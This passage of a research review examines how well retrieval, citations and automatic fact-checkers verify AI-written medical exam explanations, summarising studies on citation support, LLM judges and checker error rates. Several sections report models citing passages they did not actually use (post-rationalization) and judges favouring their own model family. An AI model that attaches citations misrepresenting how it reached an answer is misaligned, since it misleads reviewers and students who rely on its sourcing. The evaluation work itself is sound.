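### When retrieval is worth having

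Retrieval can help only if the model does not already know the answer, the library contains it, and the search finds it. Three studies from 2026 each address a different condition. All three measured whether models chose the right answer, not how well they explained it, but a model that picks the right option more often after reading a passage has presumably used information from it.

Strong models increasingly fail the first condition. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a dermatology system that searches for up to three rounds, stopping when it decides it has enough evidence. On 2,207 existing exam-style questions, retrieval raised the score of Gemma 3, a Google model from March 2025, from 76.9% to 85.5%. GPT-5 went from 92.7% to 93.0%, which could easily be chance.

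They then wrote new questions from case reports published in 2025 or later, which the models could not have seen in training. With retrieval, Gemma 3 gained 22.7 points on these questions, and even GPT-5 rose from 77.1% to 80.5%. The questions had no answer options, so some of the extra gain may come from the harder format. Still, it makes sense that retrieval helps most with recent material.

The comparison gives retrieval an advantage because Chanda and colleagues included only the questions for which the system rated the retrieved evidence sufficient, fewer than half of each set. This may still be a sensible design for a publisher, who could use the passages when they are good and treat the remaining items as unsourced.

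An anaesthesiology study tested finding a source separately from using it. Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, first gave Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, access to a standard anaesthesia textbook. Its score on 350 questions rose from 50.3% to 56.6% at best, and most of the settings tested showed no statistically reliable gain. A second experiment used the review book's own explanations of the questions as the source. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from 2025, scored 67% from memory, 90% when given the right explanation, and 84% when the system had to find that explanation among 263.

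So most of the benefit remained when the system had to search for the explanation, at least when the collection contained one written for that very question. The larger Qwen3-32B was right 96% of the time when given the right explanation, 89% when the system had to search for it, and 87% after Chen had mixed in 125 irrelevant explanations. The 4% it got wrong under the best conditions show that a model can miss an answer even when it is in the text provided.

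Students' own notes make a poor source for retrieval. Lin and Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, loaded 884 pages of study guides written by medical students into NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from the user's documents. In December 2024 it answered 74.4% of 121 dermatology questions correctly. With a blank page instead of the notes, it scored 66.9%, but much of the difference arose because it often failed to choose an option. Excluding those questions, it scored 77.8% with the blank page. ChatGPT-4o Mini scored 84.3% without notes.

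The notes made NotebookLM more consistent. It gave nearly the same answers in all three trials, presumably because it found the same excerpts each time. But on one group of difficult questions, it got 15 of 26 right with the notes and 18 of 26 without them. That is too few questions to prove anything, but Lin and Cho suspect that the search depends on keywords that harder questions leave out. Consistent answers can also mislead anyone checking them, because a model that repeats the same mistake looks reliable.

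Searching the open web did not help much either. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 282 questions that patients and relatives had asked a pancreatic cancer helpline. With web search on, GPT-5's score for covering the points that cancer specialists wanted to see fell from 73.8% to 72.8%. The score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, fell from 66.8% to 63.9%. Neither change was statistically significant.

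This suggests that retrieval adds little accuracy to exam explanations on standard textbook material, where strong models already know most of the answers. It should help more with recent guidelines, national rules and narrow specialties, although the Polish team suspected that its library covered narrow specialties least well. A publisher may still want sources for every item, even where retrieval barely improves accuracy, because a statement with a source is easier to check.

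### Error rates of newer models

Stronger models make fewer errors, but it is hard to say how many fewer because the studies count errors so differently. Zhao and colleagues found at least one factual error in 6.0% of GPT-4o's answers, while the experts in Kim and colleagues' study found at least one in 32% of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two studies' rates are close, at 53.8% and 60.5%.

Differences in the questions and in how errors were counted may explain some of the gap for GPT-4o. *PanCanBench* counted a statement as false only if two language models with web access both rejected it, while the medical experts could also mark a statement as false because it was implausible or impossible to verify. Zhao and colleagues compared their automatic count with a manual review of 100 answers and found a false-positive rate of 5.8%. If that rate applies to whole answers, a model that made no mistakes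 would have appeared to make errors in about 6% of them, so we cannot use the low figures in that study to tell a good model from a nearly perfect one.

The most recent figure for explanations of exam questions comes from Spain, where García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón audited explanations by GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model of December 2025. The model had answered 94.8% of the January 2026 exam questions correctly without a supplied library. The researchers had Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, label 238 explanations from a sample of those for correct answers. Opus found a false statement in 2 (0.8%). It rated 220 as faithful, meaning they seemed to reflect how GPT-5.2 had reached its answers, and 15 as partly faithful.

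This is far better than anything from 2023 or 2024, and even allowing for chance, the true rate of false statements by this measure is probably below 3%. But no clinician confirmed the labels, and a second Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet, agreed only modestly with Opus when it rated the same explanations for faithfulness (a kappa of 0.42). The audit would also have missed any error that Opus shares with GPT-5.2.

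The sample also left out the 44 questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong, and the older studies suggest that a good part of the faulty explanations come from such questions. If a publisher gave the model the correct answers to those 44, and a third of the resulting explanations were inaccurate, as Tong found for ChatGPT, that would add about 15 faulty explanations to the roughly 7 expected among the other 795. The overall error rate would be 2.6%, and about two-thirds of the errors would be in the 44 questions, which make up 5% of the total. A third is probably too pessimistic for a 2026 model, and no clinician-checked count seems to exist yet for explanations by the models that have followed GPT-5.2.

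## Does a link to a source show that the statement is supported?

A working link shows only that the source exists. The source may not support the statement, or it may be inadequate because it is out of date, concerns the wrong patients or lacks the authority for such a claim. Peng and Feng note that citations, as usually displayed, often show only that a source exists, and sometimes don't show even that.

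Models that cite from memory still invent sources. In August 2025, Singh and Chandrasekhar (*Accuracy Is Not Enough*, 2026) asked GPT-5 to answer 203 questions from an American exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons, giving brief reasoning and one reference for each. One reviewer looked up the references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 of the right ones. In 29 of the 88 cases, the reviewer could not find the reference or found that it did not support GPT-5's claim. The failure rate was 50% for wrong answers and 16% for right ones, which implies a rate of about 23% for the whole exam.

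A publisher with its own library can largely prevent invented sources by having the software reject any link to a passage that the search did not return. It is much harder to guarantee that the passage supports the statement. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models searched the web and wrote reports on general research questions. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts only 48% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, reached 77%. The scoring was strict, since a link at the end of a passage also had to support the unlinked sentences before it. GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% when it was allowed up to 150 steps, such as searches, instead of 2. That is one reason to give a model ten good passages rather than a hundred.

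Whether a source adequately supports a statement depends on what the reader will do with the statement. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes draft cancer guidelines in which Google's Gemini often presented results from early-phase trials as standard care. A link to such a trial would work, and the trial might well report the result, but an early-phase trial could not justify teaching the treatment as standard. Similarly, a current American guideline can be an excellent source but the wrong one for a Polish exam if the examiners follow Polish or European recommendations.

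### How to measure support

Most studies follow roughly the same four steps.

1. **Split the text.** A program or a language model divides the text into statements. Some studies use whole sentences, which are harder to support because one sentence can make several statements.
2. **Pair each statement with its source.** This needs a rule for links at the end of a paragraph, which might belong to the last sentence or to all of them.
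3. **Judge the pair.** A person or, more often, a language model decides whether the source supports the statement fully, partly or not at all. The judge has to go by the source alone and ignore what it knows about medicine.
4. **Count.** The usual results are the share of statements with full support and the share of answers in which every statement has it.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, count citations as well as statements:

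$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their sources taken together}}{\text{all statements}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement at least partly}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose an explanation makes four statements. The first has two links, one that fully supports it and one that is off topic. The second has two links that each support a different half of it. The third has one link that supports half of it, and the fourth has no link. Two of the four statements are fully supported, so recall is 50%. Four of the five links support at least half of their statement, so precision is 80%. The explanation as a whole would not count as fully supported, because two of its statements are not.

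### What SourceCheckup found

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest medical study of this kind. It used a fully automated procedure called SourceCheckup to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the statements they accompanied.

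Even with web search, about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. These results are at the better end of the range. Models without search have to produce references from their training data, and when Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to do this, all its references dated from before 2018.

The two figures for GPT-4o are consistent only if unsupported statements are concentrated in some answers, as false ones are. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. In the answers without full support, about 60% of statements must therefore have been unsupported on average, assuming that these answers were about as long as the others. If a publisher's explanations follow the same pattern,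 a reviewer could find most of those with unsupported statements by opening two or three links in each.

These results all rely on an automatic judge. Wu and colleagues had doctors assess the results independently, and the doctors' verdicts supported them. In an earlier version of the work, GPT-4 as judge agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.7 if the judge and the panel had each accepted 70% of the pairs. That is good enough to compare models, but not to approve or reject individual explanations without human review.

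### How much of the source does the judge read?

A support rate means little unless the reader knows how much of the source the judge was given. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions and the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked whether each quotation matched the source exactly, and a language model judged whether the quotation alone supported the whole sentence.

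Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its sentences, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of the sentences, compared with 76% for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues then had a language model look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that each model had read. Including that evidence raised the rate for Claude Opus 5 to 85%. Most of its sentences therefore had a basis in the guidelines, but readers could not have known that from the quotations alone.

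One sentence, for example, recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quotation recommended the aspirin but gave no starting time. Across all the models, 87% of the 3,145 cases where the quotation didn't fully support the sentence were additions like this one. Most of the others were exaggerations, such as turning "should" into "must" or extending advice for people with diabetes to everyone. Exaggerations are probably more harmful than additions, because the sentence and the quotation look so alike that the difference is easy to miss. Only two quotations in the study contradicted their sentence.

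The amount of text matters just as much in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 (August 2025), o3-mini (January 2025) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) read reports of 97 clinical trials and assessed the risk of bias, meaning the risk that the way a trial was run had distorted its results. The models explained their assessments but did not cite anything. A keyword search picked the five excerpts from the report that best matched each explanation, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported it. It judged that they did for between 60% and 65% of the assessments, with a slightly higher rate for its own explanations than for those of the other two models.

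Liang and colleagues call the remaining third or so hallucinations, which seems too harsh. The models had read the whole report, while the judge saw only five excerpts of about 1,400 characters each. Support rose steadily as the judge received one, three and then five excerpts, so more text might have raised it further. Some questions also concern things a trial report may leave out, and an excerpt can't confirm an omission. The figure of 60–65% therefore depends as much on the search as on the models, and it doesn't measure how well models cite.

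### Producing better citations

*MedCite* is mainly a method for improving citations. The model first writes its answer from retrieved passages and cites them as it goes. The system then takes each finished statement, searches PubMed again for documents that match it, has a language model choose among them, and adds these to the original citations. Wang and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods on yes/no questions from biomedical research. The results for GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version, were:

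| Method | Answers correct | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, cite while writing | 92.6% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| Write from memory, then search for sources | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| *MedCite* (both) | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

The second search makes a very large difference, and a publisher could add it to an existing system without changing the text of any explanation. It should probably begin with keywords. In a test with Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, citation recall was 78% with keyword search and 66% with a search by meaning. For a statement about chlorotoxin, the search by meaning returned an unhelpful document about calitoxin, a different toxin.

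The scores are approximate. Doctors who judged the same statements agreed well on full support (a kappa of 0.83) and less well on whether a single citation helped (0.66). The best automatic judges agreed with the doctors less than the doctors did with each other, with kappas of 0.62 and 0.54, and GPT-4o's kappa was about 0.41 on both. A 3-point gap between two scores may therefore not be real, though a 30-point gap surely is.

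### Supported but false, true but unsupported

A publisher who chooses between methods by citation support may choose the one with less accurate answers. On a second set of questions, GPT-4o was right 76% of the time when it searched first, with a citation recall of 51%. When it wrote from memory and looked for sources afterwards, it was right only 51% of the time, but its citation recall was 76%.

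Wang and colleagues explain that a source can support a statement that is hallucinated or irrelevant to the question. A source can also be accurate but about different patients, as in GPT-4o's prolactin error in the previous section.

True statements without support are even more common. In Singh and Chandrasekhar's study, GPT-5's reasoning fully matched the official explanation for 42 of the 44 right answers, yet 7 of the 44 had a bad reference. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on every trial's overall risk of bias once they had reduced the rating to two categories. The excerpts supported only about 63% of those verdicts. (The gap was smaller elsewhere. Their summary gives an accuracy of 90% to 98%, but their own results for two of the five areas of bias are around 80%.)

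The same is true of chatbots that search the web. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the attached citation supported only 30% to 46% of their claims, and many other claims were based on search results that the chatbot didn't cite. ChatGPT's claims based on uncited results scored almost as high for factual accuracy as its properly cited claims. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study likewise found GPT-4o's statements about equally accurate whether or not the reference was relevant.

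So when a check reports that a source does not support a statement, the statement is usually true and needs a better link. Deleting it would make the explanation worse, so it makes more sense to search the library again, as Zhang and colleagues did, and to send the statement to a specialist if that search finds no support.

### When the model chooses the source afterwards

Some methods openly look for sources after the text is written. A model that receives passages first may do the same thing unnoticed, by answering from memory and then citing whichever passage seems to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It describes a citation as correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also influenced what the model wrote. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a correct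 citation is also faithful.

To tell them apart, they took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a 2024 model built for writing with citations. They added the words to a passage that did not otherwise support the answer, and asked the question again. The model then cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

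The last of these figures may mean very little, because a model that already cites a passage for one sentence will often cite it again whether or not anyone has planted words in it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) showed this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* by repeating the test with a control on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. When they planted words in relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. In one case, four planted words made the model cite the plot of a Batman cartoon for the fact that Heath Ledger played the Joker. These results show that the model matches words when it picks a source, but they don't prove that the answer came from memory.

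In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models use the passages they cite. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one in all the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false fact must have used the passages, and one that gave the original fact must have used its memory. Six small open models from 2024 answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases where the answer showed which they had used. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89% of their answers from memory, even though the passages now contradicted those answers.

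Qwen2.5-14B answered from memory 8.5% of the time when the false date in the passage was off by a few years, and 17.6% of the time when it was off by more than a century. Its answers often gave the date in the passage and added that it looked wrong, which is what a publisher would want. Nobody seems to have run this test on medical explanations or on current frontier models, but a publisher could easily try it on a few hundred of its own items.

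Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic support checks could not tell which answers came from memory, and they conclude that such checks inherently cannot detect this. Their experiment doesn't quite show that. The altered passages contradicted the answers from memory, so a good judge should have caught the mismatch, but the small language models they used as judges did not. Their conclusion is still right for ordinary use. If an unaltered passage agrees with the model's memory, comparing the answer with the passage cannot show which of the two the model relied on, the passage or its memory.

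When a passage supports a statement, it hardly matters to a student following the link whether the passage was found after the statement was written. It matters more to a publisher who relies on the library to correct the model, because a passage that did not influence the text cannot have corrected it. A search for supporting passages is also likely to miss documents that disagree. Any large medical library will contain some passage that loosely fits a false statement, so a source found afterwards is weaker evidence than one the statement came from.

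### What links make easier

Links are still useful because a reviewer who doubts a statement can start by reading a paragraph instead of having to search the literature. A student who opens the link can do the same. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking references reassured them about a model's answers. One used the search chatbot Perplexity because it shows its sources. Seeing which source was used lets a doctor judge its reputation but doesn't show whether it supports the answer.

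A link saves more time when it points more precisely to the supporting text. At 250 words a minute, reading one of the Polish system's 500-word passages takes two minutes, so reading ten different passages would take twenty. The American course directors mostly needed four minutes or less per question, so they cannot have checked in that much detail. The same check might take only four minutes if each statement had a quotation of one or two sentences beside it. Zhang and colleagues expect quotations to speed up checking for this reason, but they did not time anyone.

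A link can also be unusable. Peng and Feng mention paywalls, unfamiliar languages and sources that only a specialist can follow. They suspect that when checking takes this much work, readers treat the presence of a citation as a reason not to check.

### Conclusions that no single source states

Even with perfect links, an explanation's step from general facts to a conclusion about the patient in the exam question remains unchecked, because no source states that conclusion.

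In an invented example, an exam question describes a 70-year-old woman with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and severe kidney disease. The explanation says that metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes and links to a guideline. It adds that metformin rarely causes low blood sugar, which is dangerous for older people, and links to a textbook. It concludes that she should take metformin. Both general statements are true and supported by their links, but the conclusion is dangerous because severe kidney disease rules metformin out. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to notice that the explanation cites no passage about metformin in severe kidney disease.

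Automatic support checks handle such conclusions badly. A judge that compares one sentence with one passage will find no support for either the wrong conclusion or a correct one, so its verdict can't distinguish them. Wang and colleagues' recall measure is better because it lets several sources support a statement together. However, it still uses only the sources that the model cited, and in this example those sources suggest the wrong conclusion.

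In his newsletter article *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Ashoo (2026) divides checking into three steps: confirming what the sources contain, judging whether the model interpreted them properly, and deciding whether the conclusion follows and suits the patient. He considers only the first straightforward. For the last, a physician may have to work through the whole argument again, losing much of the time the model was supposed to save. He notes that there is little direct evidence on how often physicians catch a wrong conclusion when every citation behind it is accurate.

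## What can automatic fact-checkers catch?

Automatic fact-checkers look for false statements, whether or not the text links them to a source. In the tests with the most thorough human checking, they found about 40% to 80% of the errors. The 80% figure comes from questions the developers had used to tune their system. The fact-checkers flag few correct statements, but over half of the flags can be false alarms.

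### Checking one statement at a time

In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) describe a checker they built for questions about cancer treatment. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o carries out every step except the searches.

1. **Answer.** The system searches a collection of guidelines for the seven passages closest to the question, and the model writes an answer from them.
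2. **Split.** The model divides the answer into statements, typically seven.
3. **Check.** The system searches again for each statement and finds the seven passages closest to it. The model compares the statement with them and gives a verdict, true or false. It also consults the question, so that it does not reject details about the patient that no guideline contains.
4. **Correct.** The model rewrites each false statement and the system checks the new version, for up to three rounds.
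5. **Rewrite.** The model works the corrected statements into a new version of the whole answer.

The fresh search in step 3 is important. Suppose an explanation says that troponin returns to normal within a day of a heart attack. The passages found for the exam question may all be about diagnosing chest pain, but a search for the statement itself should find a passage about how long troponin stays high. When Vladika and colleagues reused the original passages instead of searching again, the checker missed more errors and raised more false alarms.

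Medical experts then judged the verdicts and the corrected answers on four sets of questions. One set came from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists decide how to treat real cancer patients.

| | Prostate cancer | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Statements | 428 | 404 | 519 | 474 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
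| Specificity | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Hallucinations detected | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

Vladika and colleagues refined their prompts on the 50 prostate questions, where sensitivity was 78%. On the other three sets it was about 50%. This drop on every new set suggests overfitting, which means tailoring a system too closely to the examples used to develop it, although Vladika and colleagues argue that the neurology results rule this out. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to what a publisher should expect.

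The answers improved most on the tumour-board cases, which were complex and had no ready-made answer in the guidelines. Explanations of exam questions on standard textbook material are probably more like the answers in the other sets, where the checker improved between 8% and 20% of them.

A publisher can also choose between missing fewer errors and raising fewer false alarms. The checker found only 44% of the errors when its prompts had no worked examples, but 95% of its flags were correct. Adding four examples to each prompt raised the share of errors it found to 78% and lowered the share of correct flags to 61%.

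### Where the 80% in the abstract comes from

According to the paper's abstract, the system detected 80% of hallucinations, but the highest figure in the table above is 50%. The 80% is the best result from a separate experiment, in which Vladika and colleagues ran seven models on the 50 prostate questions. MedGemma 27B, a medical model that Google released in 2025, achieved it. GPT-4o detected 50%, the figure in the abstract of their December 2025 preprint. In the newer abstract, the 80% appears next to a 50% improvement in answers, but GPT-4o achieved that improvement on the tumour-board cases.

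All these detection rates are based on very few hallucinations. GPT-4o's 38% is probably three out of eight, and its 25% is probably one out of four. MedGemma's 80% is probably based on about a dozen hallucinations.

### What a checker would find in 7,000 statements

Among 1,000 explanations with seven statements each, a 3% error rate would mean 210 false statements out of 7,000. A checker with 78% sensitivity and 96% specificity would catch about 164 of them and miss 46. It would also wrongly flag 4% of the 6,790 true statements, or about 272. A reviewer who checks only the flagged statements would read about 436 instead of 7,000, and more than 60% of the flagged statements would be true.

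With 47% sensitivity and 100% specificity, the checker finds about 99 errors, misses 111 and raises no false alarms. But the specificity figure comes from only about 390 true statements, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of just under 1%, which would mean about 50 false alarms here.

The lower estimate of 46 missed errors is optimistic because it assumes the checker would catch 78% of the false statements. That rate covers every kind of fault the experts counted, including statements that lacked information or context. The checker found only a little over half of the hallucinations and inaccuracies in the prostate answers. At that rate, it would miss more than 90 of the 210 false statements.

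### A check of the checker

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a similar system with a newer model writing the answers. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions without sources, and GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model from April 2025, checked the statements in those answers against four European guidelines. The team ran this three times with each of four search methods and reviewed all 606 flags by hand. A doctor confirmed the ones they counted as real errors.

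Only 284 of the flags (47%) identified real errors. In 235 cases, the checker wrongly flagged a statement that agreed with the guideline. A further 50 flagged statements were correct according to another source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline.

To find out what the checker had missed, the doctor also reviewed 100 statements that it had accepted, without seeing any verdicts. Masimov and colleagues estimate from this that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted statements were wrong, or about 452. The checker's sensitivity was therefore about

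$$\frac{284}{284 + 452} \approx 39\%$$

The true value could be anywhere from 23% to 75% because the doctor found only five errors. Specificity is about 98%. Both figures are close to or slightly lower than what Vladika and colleagues found on new questions.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure includes only errors that the checker was still flagging when the process ended. Each answer had about seven accepted statements. If 3.2% of those were wrong, roughly one answer in five contained an error that the checker had approved, or somewhat fewer if the errors cluster in the same answers.

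They also found that a single run caught only 36% to 41% of the known errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%, and they recommend running the checker three times. Repeating the check may help less when a publisher is checking one fixed explanation. GPT-5.4 seems to have written new answers for each run, so some errors that a run "missed" may not have been in its answers at all.

Two-thirds of the real errors were wrong numbers or recommendations that were too strong, too weak or otherwise distorted. One error the checker missed put a heart-rate threshold at 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Masimov and colleagues suggest adding a program that compares the numbers and recommendation verbs in each statement with those in the guideline. This program would have caught four of the five errors the doctor found, and it would be especially useful for exam explanations because students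 memorise thresholds.

### Flag the error or rewrite it?

Automatic correction can make a true statement false, because the writing model has to revise statements that the checker wrongly rejects. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final cardiology answers. In the cancer study, 17% of the tumour-board statements that GPT-4o had wrongly flagged became false after rewriting. For MedGemma, the model behind the 80%, the figure on the prostate questions was 44%.

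A publisher who writes explanations in advance can avoid this by showing each flag to a reviewer, with the passage and the suggested correction beside it. The cancer system can also help find the passage. When GPT-4o had to pick the passage that best matched a statement, its first choice was right 75% of the time, and the right passage was among its top three 92% of the time.

Cost is hardly an obstacle. Vladika and colleagues' method processed about ten times as much text as writing the first answer alone, but in the cardiology study, writing and checking one answer cost less than two US cents. At that rate, doing the same for all 17,843 items in the Polish collection would cost about $300.

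The extra steps may not be necessary to improve the text. In a simpler method called self-refine, the model comments on its own answer and then revises it, with no new search. On 20 patient cases with fixed scoring criteria, self-refine improved GPT-4o's answers more than fact-checking did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, the two methods were about equal. However, self-refine does not record which statements were wrong, so a reviewer cannot follow up on its changes as easily.

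### Language models as judges of a whole text

A quicker check is to give a language model the whole explanation and ask for a score or a verdict. The prompt usually tells the model to act as a medical expert, defines each score, and includes the question and any reference answer. *SourceCheckup*'s automatic judge, by contrast, checks only whether a passage supports a statement.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement between LLM judges and experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely by task, scoring instructions and model. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) report one of the better results in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Nine models marked AI-written answers to German flashcard questions as correct or incorrect, and ten doctors marked 200 sets of the same answers.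 Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, reached a kappa of 0.69 with the doctors' majority verdict, and GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.62. An individual doctor reached 0.71 with the majority of the other nine.

Judging an explanation is harder. Each flashcard had a single blank to fill, and the models could compare every answer with the reference answer.

In *MedTutor*, Jang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on material closer to exam explanations. Their system uses a textbook and recent papers to turn radiology reports into teaching material and practice questions. Three radiologists and four language models from 2025 scored the output for 50 cases on a scale from 1 to 5.

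| | Radiologists | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the papers found | 2.88 | 4.20 |
| Output written by Llama 3.3 70B | 3.44 | 3.91 |
| Output written by MedGemma 27B | 3.65 | 4.16 |

The models were clearly too generous, especially about the relevance of the papers. Jang and colleagues point out that the models and the radiologists both preferred MedGemma's output, but with only two writers to rank, the two groups would agree half the time by chance. The radiologists are also an uncertain standard, since they hardly agreed with each other about the practice questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another comparison, in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

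AI judges can also be biased towards their own model family. Philipp and colleagues compared how models from different families marked the same answers. Four of the five models that judged their own answers were more lenient than outside judges, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Most were also more lenient towards other models in their family. In the comparison with self-refine, GPT-4o did the scoring and gave the small GPT-4o-mini 26.3 points but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 16.0. Vladika and colleagues suspect that their prompts suited the GPT family better, but the judge's bias may also have contributed.

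*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) lists two more biases from earlier research: judges prefer longer answers, and the order in which they see the answers influences them. Order matters only when the judge compares several answers. The evidence on length is mixed, since a later study found no preference for longer answers.

Models rarely decline to judge an answer, even when they should. In the German study, doctors could decline to mark an answer and typically did so 14% of the time on the hardest questions, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never did. A publisher therefore cannot rely on a model to flag the explanations that need a specialist.

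### Asking for errors instead of a score

A single score for a whole text can hide errors, even when a person gives it. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people rate chatbot answers to medical questions and then examine each answer section by section. Among short answers with an error in every section, the most common overall rating was fully accurate.

They also asked GPT-5, from August 2025, to point out factual errors in these answers. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then settled the disputed cases. According to their verdicts, GPT-5 had found 71% to 80% of the sections with errors, and 90% of its flags were right. These figures overstate GPT-5's accuracy, because the experts reviewed almost only sections that GPT-5 or an annotator had already flagged, and they read GPT-5's comments before deciding. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again, without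 expert review of the new flags, it did worse on both measures.

Before the experts' review, only 2% of GPT-5's flags seemed right when measured against sections where all the original annotators agreed. Most of the other flags pointed to errors that the annotators had missed. A publisher who tests a checker against one quick human review could therefore reject it for catching errors the reviewer missed.

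Results also depend on whether the checker is given short statements or a longer text. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026), GPT-4o checked 20 short statements about medicines and agreed with three pharmacists on all of them. It did less well on a longer text it had written itself, which gave advice to a woman who might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a fetus. The advice in one passage was to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test, but in another it was to stop immediately. GPT-4o missed this contradiction, even when asked to look for one.

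Automatic fact-checkers can also misjudge neat statements. *MedFact* (2025) tested models on checking Chinese medical statements against evidence. GPT-4o classified 68% of them correctly, compared with 89% for humans.

### Does a second model help?

*Psychometric Performance and Student Perceptions of AI- versus Human-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a randomised trial that compared two exams, one written by AI and checked by a second model, the other written and peer-reviewed by senior medical students. ChatGPT wrote 112 questions with explanations. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, was asked to verify each question, answer and explanation, and was then asked, "Are you sure?" If the two models disagreed, ChatGPT wrote a new question.

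The AI questions took 4.2 minutes each to produce, and the human ones took 19.6. The 258 students each sat one of the two exams, and their ratings were about equal for both. The human questions were slightly better at separating strong students from weak ones. None of these outcomes measures whether the explanations were true, so we cannot tell from the trial how many errors Gemini caught.

The human reviewers also had to answer each question before they saw the answer key, while Gemini was given the key and a fluent argument for it from the start, and this difference could matter.

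The cardiology study shows better what a second model adds. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat the cheaper model's checks with the same passages. Acting only on flags that both models raised would increase the share of flags that were real errors from 47% to 61%, but would miss 50 of the 284 real errors. GPT-5.4 also repeated 113 of the cheaper model's 235 misjudgments, so agreement between the two models does not prove that a judgment is correct.

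The second model can also check the statements that the first one accepted. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 such statements, and a doctor found that 3 of the 11 were wrong. The doctor also read 89 of the 289 undisputed statements and found that 2 were wrong. If the unread statements were wrong at the same rate, GPT-5.4 caught only about a third of the errors. Masimov and colleagues conclude that a second model could catch most of the remaining errors, but this doesn't account for the statements the doctor didn't read. Disputed statements are still a good place for a specialist to start, since about one in four was wrong, compared with about one in 45 of the undisputed statements the doctor read.

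Adding more models seems to help little. In the German flashcard study, the best panel of five agreed with the doctors no better than Gemini 3 Flash did alone.

### Errors that checker and writer share

A checker that searches the same collection as the AI writer has the same gaps and outdated guidelines. If the collection contains nothing on the topic, the cancer system must still label every statement true or false. The cardiology system can also label a statement as not settled by the passages, but it then leaves the statement in the text. A publisher should send such statements to a specialist instead.

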